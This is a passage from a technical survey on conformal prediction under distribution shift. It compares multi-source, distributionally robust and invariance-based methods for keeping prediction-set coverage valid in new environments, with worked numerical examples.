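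Wang and colleagues state that the first version reaches the target if the classifier's probabilities are exactly right, but their proof has a gap. They assume that the new score is still exchangeable with its source's calibration scores once the classifier's output is known, which can be false when difficult cases look different from easy ones.

Suppose hospitals A and B each supply half of the new patients, and the target coverage is 90%. A third of A's patients look like B's patients and have large errors, while everyone else has small errors. A patient who looks like B's has a 25% probability of coming from A and a 75% probability of coming from B. Small errors make up two thirds of A's calibration scores and all of B's, and 0.25 × 2/3 + 0.75 × 1 is about 0.92. A small threshold therefore satisfies the formula, but the resulting prediction sets miss the true outcome for all of A's patients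 with large errors. These are a sixth of all patients, so coverage is 83%.

The second version avoids this problem because it would use shares of 50% and 50%. Under those shares a small threshold reaches only 83%, so the formula requires a larger one. But the classifier's average probabilities must match the true shares in every possible test environment. If one possible environment consists entirely of cases from A, the probabilities for A must average 100% there, so each must be 100%. The classifier must then recognise every source with certainty.

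Identifying the environment an input came from is nearly possible for families of objects in photographs, but the records of two hospitals may look alike. If the inputs in the running example contained no information about their source, a classifier trained on equal numbers of cases from the three environments would always assign each a probability of one third. The method would then use the pooled threshold of 3.13, which covers 70% of cases in the noisy environment.

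Wang and colleagues also tried a version for calibration data without source labels. It keeps only the calibration images most similar to the new one (a tenth of them in the main experiment) and gives more weight to the closest. This version has no coverage proof. It reached the target coverage in most of the 100 environments, though coverage varied more than with the classifiers.

### Transforming new cases to look like the calibration data

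Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow*, take a different approach. A normalizing flow is a neural network that transforms one distribution into another and can be run backwards. Theirs has one branch for inputs and another for outcomes, so it can transform a new input before the outcome is known:

1. Train the flow so that cases from each source, once transformed, resemble the calibration data as closely as possible. The training minimises the average Wasserstein distance over the sources, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.
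2. Transform the new input, and compute a prediction set for it from the calibration data.
3. Use the outcome branch in reverse to turn this set into a set of original outcomes.

The method does not require knowing each source's share of the mixture, because the distance for a mixture is at most the weighted average of the distances for its sources. It also targets 90% coverage for every input, which is a stricter goal than the other methods have.

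The guarantee is not exact in practice. It requires the transformed test cases to follow the calibration distribution exactly, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a trained flow may not achieve this. In the basic version, the flow cannot achieve it for every mixture unless the sources are identical, because a reversible transformation cannot turn two different distributions into the same one. The version in the experiments adds random noise when it transforms outcomes, which relaxes this restriction for outcomes but not for inputs. The prediction sets in step 2 also have only approximate coverage at each input.

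Xu and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets, including intensive care records, traffic and influenza data. Each dataset had three sources, and each trial used 100 random mixtures of them. Overall coverage was close to the 90% target. They also looked for the group of similar inputs, containing at least a tenth of the test cases, where coverage was furthest from 90% in either direction. This gap was smaller than with any of the five comparison methods, but it did not disappear. The sets could be large, because the added noise carries no information about which source a case comes from. A variant that uses such information produced considerably smaller sets.

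## How much does it help to assume that the new environment is close to the old ones?

A guarantee for mixtures of the sources covers only distributions in their convex hull. This excludes a hospital where stays are slightly harder to predict than at the hardest source. One remedy is to assume that the new environment is within a given distance ρ of the old ones, and to choose prediction sets that work in the worst environment within that distance. Statisticians call this distributional robustness, and the permitted distributions form a "ball" of radius ρ.

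The extra width is modest for small distances but grows quickly for larger ones. The source data cannot show how large the radius should be.

### The worst case as a coin flip

In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) start with a single source and a threshold that covers a share β of the cases there. They ask how low the threshold's coverage z can be in an environment whose f-divergence from the source is at most ρ.

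1. For each case, record only whether the prediction set covers the outcome. Each environment then becomes a coin that lands on "covered" with probability β in the source and z in the new environment.
2. Throwing away information cannot increase an f-divergence. The two coins are therefore at most ρ apart, which means that β f(z/β) + (1 − β) f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ρ.
3. Let g(β) be the smallest z that satisfies this inequality. Coverage in the new environment is at least g(β).
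4. Some environment in the ball has exactly this coverage. To construct it, multiply the probability of every covered case in the source by g(β)/β, and that of every missed case by (1 − g(β))/(1 − β).

To guarantee coverage of 1 − α in every environment in the ball, we can use split conformal prediction with a higher target level β*, chosen so that g(β*) = 1 − α. The threshold is the β*-quantile of the source scores. The level β* depends on α, ρ and f, but not on the model, the score or the data.

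Take α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05. For total variation, f(t) = |t − 1|/2, and the left side of the inequality simplifies to β − z. So g(β) = β − ρ, and the level is 0.95. For the chi-squared divergence with f(t) = (t − 1)²/2, the inequality becomes

(β − z)² / (2β(1 − β)) ≤ ρ,

so g(β) = β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)). Setting this to 0.9 gives a level of about 0.961. The KL divergence, with f(t) = t log t, has no such formula, but a numerical search gives 0.969.

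The table shows what these levels mean when the source errors are normal with standard deviation 1. Its last column gives the lowest coverage an ordinary 90% threshold could have anywhere in the ball.

| Ball of radius 0.05 | Level | Threshold | Calibration cases for a finite threshold | Worst coverage of the ordinary threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.900 | 1.64 | 9 | 90% |
| Total variation | 0.950 | 1.96 | 19 | 85% |
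| Chi-squared | 0.961 | 2.07 | 25 | 81% |
| KL | 0.969 | 2.15 | 31 | 79% |

The meaning of a radius of 0.05 depends on the divergence. For chi-squared it also depends on the paper, because Zou and Liu leave out the factor of one half, and with their definition the level is 0.949. One threshold can also guarantee coverage under several divergences. A level of 0.961 gives 90% coverage in every environment within 0.05 of the source in chi-squared, within 0.061 in total variation or within 0.035 in KL.

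These distances depend only on the distribution of the scores. Computing a score discards information, so the score distributions of two environments are never further apart than their joint distributions of X and Y. A new hospital can have very different patients and still be inside the ball, as long as the model's errors on them have nearly the same distribution as before.

With n independent calibration scores, the threshold is the score with rank ⌈(n + 1)β*⌉. Coverage in the source then averages at least β*. Because g is convex, coverage in the new environment averages at least g(β*) = 1 − α. If the true distance exceeds ρ, guaranteed coverage declines gradually. Sets built for a chi-squared radius of 0.05 still have guaranteed coverage of 87% at a distance of 0.1 and 84% at 0.2.

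With total variation, the level reaches 1 once ρ reaches α, because the ball then includes environments where a share α of cases have arbitrarily large scores. If errors have no upper limit, no finite threshold is then enough. Chi-squared and KL levels, by contrast, always stay below 1, since both divergences are infinite when scores that never occur in the source have positive probability in the new environment. The theory of Cauchois and colleagues requires this property and so excludes total variation, but the formula for total variation is still correct.

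### Estimating the radius from variation within the source

Cauchois and colleagues propose estimating the radius from how much a threshold's coverage varies across parts of the existing data. They reason that a future environment may resemble some part of the present one, such as its older patients.

1. Choose a minimum share of the data, for instance a third.
2. Draw many random directions in the space of inputs. Each direction is a weighted sum of the inputs, which puts the patients in order from low to high.
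3. In each direction, look at all bands of neighbouring patients that contain at least a third of the data, and find the band with the worst coverage.
4. Raise the threshold until this worst band reaches the target in most directions, for instance 95% of them.
5. Work out which radius ρ would have given the same threshold.

A faster version fits a linear regression of the scores on the inputs and checks only the direction in which the scores rise. This finds the worst direction under strong assumptions, which hold, for example, if the inputs are normally distributed and the noise increases along a single direction.

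The distribution of Y given X is the same in all the bands, so they differ only in their inputs. The estimate therefore contains no information about how much that distribution might change. The resulting ball includes conditional shifts of the same size, but the data give no reason to expect a conditional shift to be that small.

Apart from sampling error, the estimated chi-squared radius also cannot exceed about 0.07, however far away the next environment is. This is because a band with a third of the cases can have at most three times the overall miss rate, so a source level of 96.7% always satisfies step 4 at a 90% target.

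In a simulation with a 95% target, Cauchois and colleagues shifted the inputs and varied how wrong the model was. Ordinary conformal intervals lost more coverage the worse the model became, while the robust intervals kept their coverage over a wide range. When the model was right, the robust intervals were only slightly wider than the ordinary ones.

A more realistic test used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image collections. Other researchers had built new test sets for both by carefully repeating the original procedure. Ordinary conformal sets covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images against a target of 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images against a target of 90%. The robust sets covered more of the new images with each of three ways of estimating the radius, and were not much larger.

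The coin-flip inequality also works in reverse, giving the minimum size of a shift from the drop it caused. The drop from 95% to 88% implies a chi-squared distance of at least 0.052, and the drop from 90% to 80% implies at least 0.056. Even a deliberate attempt to reproduce the same data therefore produced a shift outside a ball of radius 0.05.

Coverage can still hold in an environment outside the ball. Cauchois and colleagues shifted nine regression datasets by making cases at one end of the main direction of variation more common, and built robust intervals with a fixed chi-squared radius of 0.01. On five of the datasets, ordinary intervals fell short of 95% coverage and the robust ones exceeded it on average. The reported distances for these five range from 0.02 to 3.65, all larger than the radius, so the guarantee did not apply, but the shifts reduced coverage less than the worst shifts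 at the same distances would have.

### A ball around several sources

Zou and Liu extend the result to the convex hull. If a threshold covers at least a share β of the cases in every source, it covers at least β under every mixture of the sources, and at least g(β) in any environment within ρ of some mixture. They therefore use the smallest threshold that covers a share β* of the cases in the hardest source. In the running example, where the standard deviations are 1, 1 and 3, a total variation radius of 0.05 gives the threshold of 5.88 from the earlier comparison. A chi-squared radius of 0.05, with the factor of one half, gives 6.20.

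Zou and Liu give two reasons not to pool the sources and draw a single ball around the pool, although this would be simpler. The proportions of the underlying mixture may be unknown, in which case the user cannot tell which environments the guarantee includes. Worse, the ball may exclude one of the sources. If a source supplies a share λ of the pool, its KL divergence from the pool can be as large as log(1/λ), which is 1.1 for three equal sources and 2.3 for ten. They present this as the exact distance, but the source is closer to the pool if its cases can look like those from other sources.

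In the running example, overlap does not remove the problem. The pooled threshold of 3.13 covers 90% of the pool and 70% of the noisy environment, so their total variation distance is at least 0.2. Using a ball of radius 0.05 around the pool raises the threshold to 4.32, which still covers only 85% of the noisy environment. The convex hull of the sources includes every source even at radius zero.

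The guarantee so far assumes that the score distributions of the sources are known exactly. For a finite sample, Zou and Liu allow for an error of up to ε in every source's estimated coverage and raise the level to

ε + g⁻¹((1 − α) / (1 − 2 Σ exp(−2nₖε²))),

where nₖ is the number of calibration cases from source k. The sum accounts for the chance that some error exceeds ε, and the user picks the ε that makes the level lowest.

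This correction requires many cases and raises the threshold considerably. With three sources and a total variation radius of 0.05, until each source has about 1,700 cases, the level stays above 1 and no finite threshold qualifies. With 2,000 cases each, the level is 0.996, and the threshold in the running example is about 8.7 instead of 5.88.

A correction that needs less calibration data follows from arguments already given. It runs split conformal prediction with target β* separately in each source and uses the largest threshold. Averaged over calibration samples, coverage is then at least β* in every source and every mixture of sources, so by the convexity of g it is at least 1 − α in the new environment. For a total variation radius of 0.05, this needs only 19 calibration cases per source.

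Zou and Liu tested their method on the simulation already described, where only the noise differs, and on a second simulation in which two sources had different inputs. The target environment in the second simulation combined the sources' inputs in equal parts but had a different noise level. Ordinary split conformal prediction again fell short of its target coverage, while the corrected sets exceeded theirs at every level in both simulations. Zou and Liu did not test on real data because they did not know how to set the radius for existing datasets.

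### Small changes to every case, large changes to a few

An f-divergence compares how often each score occurs in two environments, but not how far apart the scores are. If errors at the source never exceed 5 days and a new hospital has a few errors of 5.1 days, the chi-squared and KL divergences are infinite, even though a slightly higher threshold would cover the new errors.

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, use a distance that separates small changes to all cases from large changes to a few. Their ball contains every environment that can be reached from the source by moving each case by at most ε and then replacing up to a share ρ of the cases with anything.

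The worst environment in this ball is easy to describe in terms of scores. It raises every score by ε, then takes a share ρ of the cases just below the threshold and pushes them above it. If F(q) is the coverage of threshold q in the source, coverage in this environment is F(q − ε) − ρ. The right threshold is therefore

the (1 − α + ρ)-quantile of the source scores, plus ε.

With ε = 0 this is the total variation result, so a finite bound again in general requires ρ to be smaller than α. The two steps can also describe changes to the inputs and outcomes themselves. If moving a case by one unit changes its score by at most k, then moving it by ε changes the score by at most kε.

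Suppose the source errors are normal with standard deviation 1, and a user wants protection against that standard deviation doubling. If this were the only possible shift, a threshold of 3.29 would be enough for 90% coverage. The table shows the threshold that each kind of ball requires when it is just large enough to include the noisier environment. A Lévy–Prokhorov ball can include it with a smaller ε if ρ is larger, so the table uses the pair that gives the lowest threshold.

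| Ball | Size needed to include the noisier environment | Threshold | Calibration cases for a finite threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.32 | infinite | – |
| Chi-squared | infinite | infinite | – |
| KL | 0.81 | about 4.4 | about 82,000 |
| Lévy–Prokhorov | ε = 1.27, ρ = 0.057 | 3.29 | 23 |

The Lévy–Prokhorov ball does best here. With the best choice of ε and ρ, its threshold is 3.29, no higher than the noisier environment alone requires, because that environment is the worst one in the ball. Finding these values requires knowing the shift, however. A ball with ε = 1.96 and ρ = 0.014 also includes the noisier environment, but its threshold is about 3.7. The KL ball includes environments in which very large errors are thousands of times more common than in the source, so its level is 0.99999.

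Aolaritei and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, with a target coverage of 90%. They added noise to every pixel and changed between 1% and 5% of the labels. Ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as these changes grew, while the Lévy–Prokhorov and chi-squared methods both kept coverage at 90% or more. The Lévy–Prokhorov sets were much smaller than the chi-squared sets for the digits and about the same size for ImageNet.

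These tests favoured both methods because the researchers knew how they had altered the images. They set ρ to the share of changed labels. The theoretical value of ε was far too cautious, so they used twice the noise level, which worked in practice. They tuned the chi-squared radius separately for each setting.

A third test used camera-trap photographs from new locations, where nobody knew the size of the shift. Aolaritei and colleagues measured coverage for a grid of values of ε and ρ. The pairs that just reached 90% coverage gave sets of about 7 labels out of 182. So suitable values exist, but finding them required the labels of the test images. Aolaritei and colleagues leave automatic methods for choosing ε and ρ to future work.

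The Wasserstein distance also accounts for the size of changes. For scores, it equals the area between the coverage curves of the two environments, so it limits the average gap over all thresholds rather than the gap at any particular threshold. If every score is 1.00 in the source and 1.01 in the new environment, the distance is only 0.01, but a threshold of 1.00 goes from covering every case to covering none.

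Xu, Xie and Chen (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, use this distance to train a better model instead of guaranteeing coverage for the worst environment within a fixed distance. They derive an upper bound on the loss of coverage that separates the effect of a change in X from that of a change in Y given X. Their method lowers this bound by reweighting the data and adding a penalty when the model learns its representation of the inputs. On six datasets, it reduced the gap between actual and intended coverage to 3.2%, with sets 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case approach. The sets are smaller partly because the method accepts some loss of coverage. Users can trade coverage against set size, but they do not get a guarantee at the full target.

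### Keeping the ball for what cannot be observed

A ball around the joint distribution has to make room for every change in the inputs, even though unlabelled records from the new hospital would show most of those changes. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, therefore treat the two parts of the shift differently:

1. Use unlabelled cases from the new environment to estimate how much more common each input is there than in the source, and weight the calibration scores accordingly.
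2. Choose a radius ρ for the divergence between the old and new distributions of Y given X. This bound has to hold at almost every x. Find the level β* as before.
3. Use the β*-quantile of the weighted scores as the threshold.

With the correct weights, step 1 gives coverage of at least β* in an imaginary environment that has the new inputs and the old relationship between X and Y. The coin-flip argument then applies separately at each x. Since g is convex, averaging over the new inputs gives coverage of at least g(β*) = 1 − α.

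KL divergence makes the saving easy to calculate, because the distance between two joint distributions is the distance between their input distributions plus the average distance between their distributions of Y given X. In a simulation with 50 inputs, Ai and Ren fixed the conditional part at 0.01 and shifted the input means by three amounts, giving KL distances of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64 between the input distributions. For the largest shift, a ball around the joint distribution needs a radius of 0.65. This raises the threshold's level to 0.99994, and a finite threshold then requires about 17,000 calibration cases. The simulation had 1,000, and the joint method often produced intervals of infinite length. If weights handle the shift in inputs, the radius is only 0.01 and the level is 0.937.

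When ρ equalled the true value of 0.01, this method's coverage was almost exactly 90% because the simulated environment was the worst one in the ball. As in step 4 of the coin-flip argument, the shift multiplied the probability of errors below 1.86 by 0.96 and that of larger errors by 1.59. Most other shifts of the same size would have left coverage above 90%. Weighting without a ball and ordinary conformal prediction both gave coverage below 90%.

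Ai and Ren found a similar pattern in three further datasets, with a target coverage of 80%. In one, they used census data from New York to predict whether people in South Dakota earned more than $50,000 a year. Weighting alone improved coverage but left it below 80%. Using a ball around the joint distribution raised coverage far above 80%, and the combined method came close to 80% for a wide range of radii. The results were much the same for a study of which news headlines people would share and for partly simulated data on an educational programme.

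The weights are estimates, and errors in them reduce coverage. Coverage falls by at most half the average error in the weights, multiplied by the slope of g at β*. For the chi-squared ball in the first table, this slope is about 1.75, so a ball makes the method more sensitive to errors in the weights. Ai and Ren also offer a version that adds a model of how the scores depend on the inputs. Its coverage loss depends mainly on the product of the errors in the weights and in that model, so the loss is small if either is accurate.

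Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, apply the same idea to robots that move among people or vehicles. They assume that behaviour depends on something the robot can observe, such as traffic density. A generative model produces synthetic calibration data for the current density, and a ball around the synthetic data allows for the model's errors. This ball can be smaller than one covering every possible traffic density. In a simulator, this method led to fewer safety violations than calibration on one fixed dataset. Synthetic data without a ball were not enough, even when they were close to the real conditions.

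### What if nobody knows the radius?

Each of these guarantees holds only if the new environment is inside the ball, and the two-worlds argument shows that unlabelled data cannot show whether it is. World B, where stays at the eleventh hospital are unrelated to the inputs, lies far outside any reasonable ball, so choosing a reasonable radius rules it out by assumption.

Zou and Liu reply that other fields accept guarantees of this kind. Theorems on adversarial robustness, for example, protect a classifier only against changes to an image up to a given size. This is a fair defence of the theorem, though it is less helpful to a hospital that has to choose how large a shift to allow for. For images, a researcher can choose the size at which people would start to notice the change, but differences between hospitals have no such natural limit.

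Ai and Ren suggest using a small labelled sample from the new environment to estimate an upper bound on the radius. But with only nine labelled cases from that environment, split conformal prediction can give a finite threshold at a 90% target, without assuming anything about how far apart the environments are. Estimating how far the distribution of Y given X has moved at every x would probably take many more cases. A labelled sample therefore seems more useful for calibration than for choosing a radius.

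Their other suggestion is to compute prediction sets for a range of radii and let the user weigh size against protection. A user can also start with sets of an acceptable size and work out how large a shift they can tolerate. For example, sets that cover 99% of the source cases still cover at least 90% of cases up to a total variation distance of 0.09, a chi-squared distance of 0.41 or a KL distance of 0.14. The next environment may still be outside these limits, but the drops in coverage seen in past shifts give some idea of what is plausible. The new ImageNet test set was at least 0.10 from the original in total variation, which is beyond the 0.09 limit.

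The choice of divergence matters as much as the radius. Consider a user who wants to keep 90% coverage under any shift that would reduce the coverage of an ordinary threshold from 90% to 80%. The smallest chi-squared ball that allows such a drop requires a level of 0.963, and the smallest KL ball requires 0.966. The smallest total variation ball has radius 0.10, so no finite threshold is enough if the errors are unbounded. The three balls allow the same loss at the ordinary threshold but differ in how large the additional errors can be, and the user cannot tell from the source data which ball is right.

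With several sources, leaving out each one in turn and measuring how much coverage drops there gives only a lower limit on the distances needed to set the radius. The drops apply to the next environment only if it is no more unusual than the old ones. A user who assumes that environments are exchangeable does not need a radius, because the quantile-of-quantiles method of Duchi and colleagues gives a threshold with (α, δ)-coverage directly. A ball is more useful when the next environment is not a random draw but there is outside reason to expect only a small change, as with a new version of the same sensor.

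## What does an invariant relationship guarantee?

A ball around the old environments protects only against changes of limited size. Some larger changes leave at least part of the relationship between inputs and outcome the same. A new hospital may have much older patients and different equipment, yet patients of the same age with the same illness may do as well there as elsewhere. If such a relationship also holds in the new environment, the inputs can change by any amount. The guarantee for a prediction set then depends on how much of the relationship stays the same.

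### A good input that stops working

Suppose Y is a patient's blood sugar, X₁ measures what the patient has eaten, and X₂ is the reading of a wearable sensor. In standardised units,

Y = X₁ + ε and X₂ = Y + η,

where X₁ and ε are standard normal, η is the sensor's error, and all three are independent. In the training data, η is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5.

The best prediction from both inputs is 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂. Its error is 0.2ε − 0.8η, with a standard deviation of 0.45, so a 90% interval has a half-width of 0.74. If we predict from X₁ alone, the error is ε and the half-width is 1.64. Anyone looking only at the training data would use both inputs, because the intervals are less than half as wide.

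Now a new hospital buys cheaper sensors, and the standard deviation of η becomes 3. The error of the two-input prediction then has a standard deviation of 2.41, and coverage falls to about 24%. The interval based on X₁ still has 90% coverage because it doesn't use the sensor.

The table shows the coverage of three intervals, each set to 90% coverage in training, after a change in one part of the system. The last column is for an interval that uses neither input and always runs from −2.33 to 2.33.

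| Change in the new environment | X₁ and X₂ (±0.74) | X₁ alone (±1.64) | No inputs (±2.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor error η: 0.5 to 3 | 24% | 90% | 90% |
| Spread of X₁: 1 to 3 | 90% | 90% | 54% |
| Noise ε: 1 to 2 | 81% | 59% | 70% |

Only the interval based on X₁ remains valid under both a change of sensor and a change of diet. But it performs worst when the noise ε grows, even though X₁ still predicts the average outcome correctly.

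### Searching for the invariant inputs

A user who doesn't know how the data arise can look for inputs whose relationship with Y is the same in all the available environments. Invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, introduced, does this with hypothesis tests. The basic version assumes a linear relationship

Y = μ + X_S · γ + ε,

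where S is an unknown subset of the inputs, and ε is independent of X_S and has the same distribution in every environment. The distribution of the inputs can differ between environments in any way.

1. For each subset of the inputs, including the empty one, test whether it could be S. A fast version of the test fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment as in the others.
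2. Discard the subsets that the test rejects.
3. Report the inputs that appear in every remaining subset.

If an environment changes other variables but not how Y responds to its direct causes, the distribution of Y given those causes stays the same, so the set of direct causes is invariant. Because other sets can also be invariant, the method keeps only the variables that appear in every surviving set.

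With unlimited data from two hospitals, the sensor example gives these results:

| Difference between the two hospitals | Subsets that survive | Inputs reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | all four | none |
| Sensor error only | {X₁} and the empty set | none |
| Spread of X₁ only | {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} | X₁ |
| Both | {X₁} | X₁ |

If only the sensors differ, Y has the same distribution at both hospitals, so the empty set passes the invariance test and the method returns no predictors. If only the patients' diets differ, the method correctly returns X₁ but does not indicate that the sensor might change later.

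Peters and colleagues applied the method to experiments in which biologists switched off single genes. The activity of one gene varied more in these experiments than in undisturbed cells, so the empty set of predictors failed the test. The difference was no longer significant given the activity of a second gene, so the set containing only that second gene passed.

### What the 95% refers to

If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, Peters and colleagues prove that

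P(every reported input belongs to S) ≥ 95%.

This holds because the reported inputs all belong to S whenever S passes its test, which happens at least 95% of the time. The guarantee therefore limits only false claims about causes, and a method that never reported any inputs would satisfy it. It does not give the share of future patients whose outcomes will fall within an interval.

The reported inputs may not even be suitable for prediction. If Y has two causes and the method finds only one, the distribution of Y given that cause can change whenever the distribution of the other cause changes. The reported inputs can all be causes even when the method misses others, but missing a cause can reduce coverage, as the last column of the first table illustrates.

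Even when a relationship is invariant across the observed environments, its invariance in the next one remains an assumption. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) distinguishes the observed environments from the much larger collection that a user cares about, and the tests cover only the observed ones. The causal argument makes the assumption more plausible when the new environment does not act directly on the outcome. A new sensor meets this condition in the blood sugar example, but a new discharge policy would not meet it if the outcome were length of stay.

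### If the noise is the same everywhere

The strongest kind of invariance is the one that the basic version of invariant causal prediction assumes, with any function f in place of the linear one:

Y = f(X_S) + ε,

where ε is independent of X_S and has the same distribution in every environment, including the new one. Take the score s(x, y) = |y − f(x_S)|. At the true outcome it equals |ε|, which has nothing to do with the environment. If the cases are independent, the n calibration scores and the new score are n + 1 draws from a single distribution. They are exchangeable, and the usual rank argument gives coverage of at least 1 − α.

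This guarantee holds in finite samples for any new environment that keeps the relationship, however much its input distribution has shifted. The calibration cases can come from a single environment or be pooled from any mix of them, although having several environments helps in finding S.

Coverage is also the same at every value of x_S. This does not contradict the impossibility results for coverage at every input, because those results assume nothing about how Y depends on X. Coverage can still vary with the inputs outside S. If the sensor in the example reads two units above X₁, blood sugar is probably high, and in the training environment the interval based on X₁ covers only 54% of such patients. Overall coverage is still 90%, but a doctor who can see the reading would have reason to distrust the interval.

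In practice f is an estimate f̂, and the score becomes

|ε + f(X_S) − f̂(X_S)|.

The estimation error depends on X_S, so the distribution of the scores can change with the inputs. Suppose a model estimates the slope of X₁ as 0.9 instead of 1. In training, this error only raises the threshold from 1.64 to 1.65. In a new environment where X₁ averages 10 instead of 0, the predictions are too low by 1 on average, and coverage drops to 74%. Ordinary split conformal prediction keeps its coverage even with a bad model because the model's errors affect calibration and test cases equally, but here they are larger in the test cases.

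If the estimate f̂ is within b of f at all relevant inputs, adding 2b to the threshold restores the guarantee, because errors in f̂ can lower the threshold by at most b and raise the new score by at most b. This bound on the estimation error is hard to justify for inputs far outside the training data, which are the inputs that make invariance attractive.

The choice of S is also uncertain. The proof that Peters and colleagues use for regression coefficients suggests a remedy, which is to compute a conformal prediction set for each subset that the tests do not reject and report the union of these sets. The union excludes the new outcome only if the tests reject the true S or the prediction set based on S excludes the outcome. If the tests and the prediction sets each have a 5% error rate, and f is known or learned exactly, coverage is therefore at least 90%.

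Taking the union makes the prediction set wider. If only the sensors differ between the training hospitals, the empty set and {X₁} both remain candidates. For a patient with X₁ = 3, the empty set gives a 95% interval from −2.77 to 2.77, and {X₁} gives one from 1.04 to 4.96. Their union is 7.7 units long, nearly twice the length of the interval from {X₁} alone.

### If only the distribution of Y given X_S is the same

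A weaker assumption is that the distribution of Y given X_S is the same in every environment, but its shape may depend on X_S. Outcomes may be harder to predict for older patients, for instance, as long as this is equally true at every hospital. Peters and colleagues prove that the assumption is equivalent to

Y = g(X_S, ε),

with the same function g and the same distribution of ε everywhere, and ε independent of X_S. The noise no longer has to be something that one adds to a prediction.

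Pooled calibration with absolute errors can now fail. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for patients under 70 and 3 for older patients, and a third of the calibration patients are older. As in the running example with three environments, the pooled threshold is 3.13, and a hospital that treats only older patients gets 70% coverage.

Unlike in that example, the records here include age. Separate thresholds of 1.64 and 4.93 give 90% coverage in each age group, and therefore in every hospital, whatever its mix of ages. Dividing each error by the standard deviation for the patient's age works equally well.

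Even under the weaker assumption, a suitable score has the same distribution in every environment. Let F(y | x_S) be the probability that the outcome is at most y given x_S. If Y is continuous, F(Y | X_S) is uniform on [0, 1] at every x_S and in every environment. The score |F(y | x_S) − 1/2| therefore has the same distribution everywhere, and pooled calibration is valid again. But the user has to estimate a whole conditional distribution, and errors in that estimate again vary with the inputs.

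The alternative is to keep a simple score and correct for the change in the inputs. Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, point out that if the distribution of Y given X is the same in all environments, prediction in a new one is only a problem of covariate shift. Reweighting the calibration cases then restores coverage, provided the weights are correct. They suggest treating several sources as a single mixture and computing the weights relative to that mixture, but leave developing this idea to future work.

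Lei and Candès assume invariance given all the inputs. If it holds only for a subset S, both the score and the weights must use that subset. In the sensor example, the relationship between Y and the two inputs has changed, and weights based on the inputs cannot correct for that. Reweighting the training cases to match the new, more variable distribution of X₁ and X₂ leaves coverage at 24%. In training, the error of the two-input prediction has the same distribution at every value of the inputs, so no choice of weights changes the threshold of 0.74.

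### If only the average outcome is the same

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a still weaker form of invariance. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed it for data such as images, where the raw inputs are pixels and no subset of them is likely to be invariant. Their standard illustration is a classifier that learns to recognise cows by the green pasture behind them and fails when it sees a cow on a beach. IRM tries to learn a representation Φ(X), such as the shape of the animal, for which one and the same predictor is the best possible in every training environment. With squared error, the best predictor is the conditional mean, so the requirement is that

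E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is the same in every environment, for every h that occurs in all of them.

Checking this for a neural network is hard, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a simpler condition. They multiply the predictions by a number w and ask whether moving w slightly away from 1 would reduce the error in any environment. Their practical algorithm, IRMv1, minimises the total error plus a penalty for violating this condition:

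Σ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (derivative of Rₑ(w · Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²,

where Φ now stands for the whole prediction, Rₑ is its average loss in environment e, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the sum is over the training environments.

The sensor example shows how the penalty works. For a prediction aX₁ + bX₂, it is zero in an environment where η has standard deviation s if

(a + b)(1 − a − b) + b(1 − b) − b²s² = 0.

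If two hospitals have different values of s, subtracting one equation from the other leaves b² times a nonzero number equal to 0, so b must be 0. Then a is 0 or 1, and a = 1 gives the smaller error. With a strong enough penalty, IRM therefore selects X₁ from two hospitals that differ only in their sensors, while invariant causal prediction selects no variables in this case.

However, the condition does not require the noise to be the same size in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues deliberately allow the noise variance of Y to change within a finite range, because noise varies in real problems and the best prediction stays the same. They criticise invariant causal prediction for comparing whole distributions of residuals, which leads it to reject the right inputs when the noise changes. This is a reasonable complaint for point prediction, but prediction sets depend on the distribution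 of the residuals.

The first example in "Invariant Risk Minimization" shows that coverage can fall even when the mean is exactly invariant. It resembles the sensor example, but the noise in Y has variance 10 in the first training environment and 20 in the second. Suppose the noise is normal and IRM has found the correct prediction, X₁. With equal amounts of data from both environments, the pooled 90% threshold for the absolute error is 6.35, which covers 96% of cases in the first environment and 84% in the second. In a new environment with variance 40, X₁ is still the best available prediction, but the same threshold covers only 68% of cases.

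An upper limit on the variance, which has to come from outside the data, is enough for a guarantee, but it can require much wider intervals than a known noise distribution would. By Chebyshev's inequality, an outcome whose variance is at most v lies further than t from its mean with probability at most v/t². An interval of half-width √(v/α) around the mean therefore has coverage of at least 1 − α for every noise distribution within the limit. With v = 40 and α = 0.1, the half-width is 20, whereas normal noise with variance 40 needs only 10.4.

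Binary outcomes are an exception. If Y is 0 or 1, its conditional mean is the probability that it is 1, which determines the whole conditional distribution. So if the mean of Y given the representation is invariant, its distribution given the representation is too, and only covariate shift in the representation remains.

### Does IRM find the invariance?

All this assumes that IRM learns an invariant representation. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training environments extends to all environments if everything is linear and there are enough sufficiently different training environments. With d inputs and a representation of rank r, the theorem requires more than d − r + d/r environments, so more than 12 if d = 20 and r = 10. They could not prove a nonlinear version. In their simulations with 20 inputs and only three environments, IRM recovered the right weights far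 more accurately than ordinary training did.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied a classification problem in which some features have a fixed relationship with the label (invariant features) and others have one that changes between environments (varying features). They found that, even with unlimited data from each environment, linear IRM relies on varying features unless there are more environments than varying features. With fewer environments, some classifier that uses only varying features has a lower training error than the best invariant classifier. For images, the number of varying features could be far larger than any realistic number of environments.

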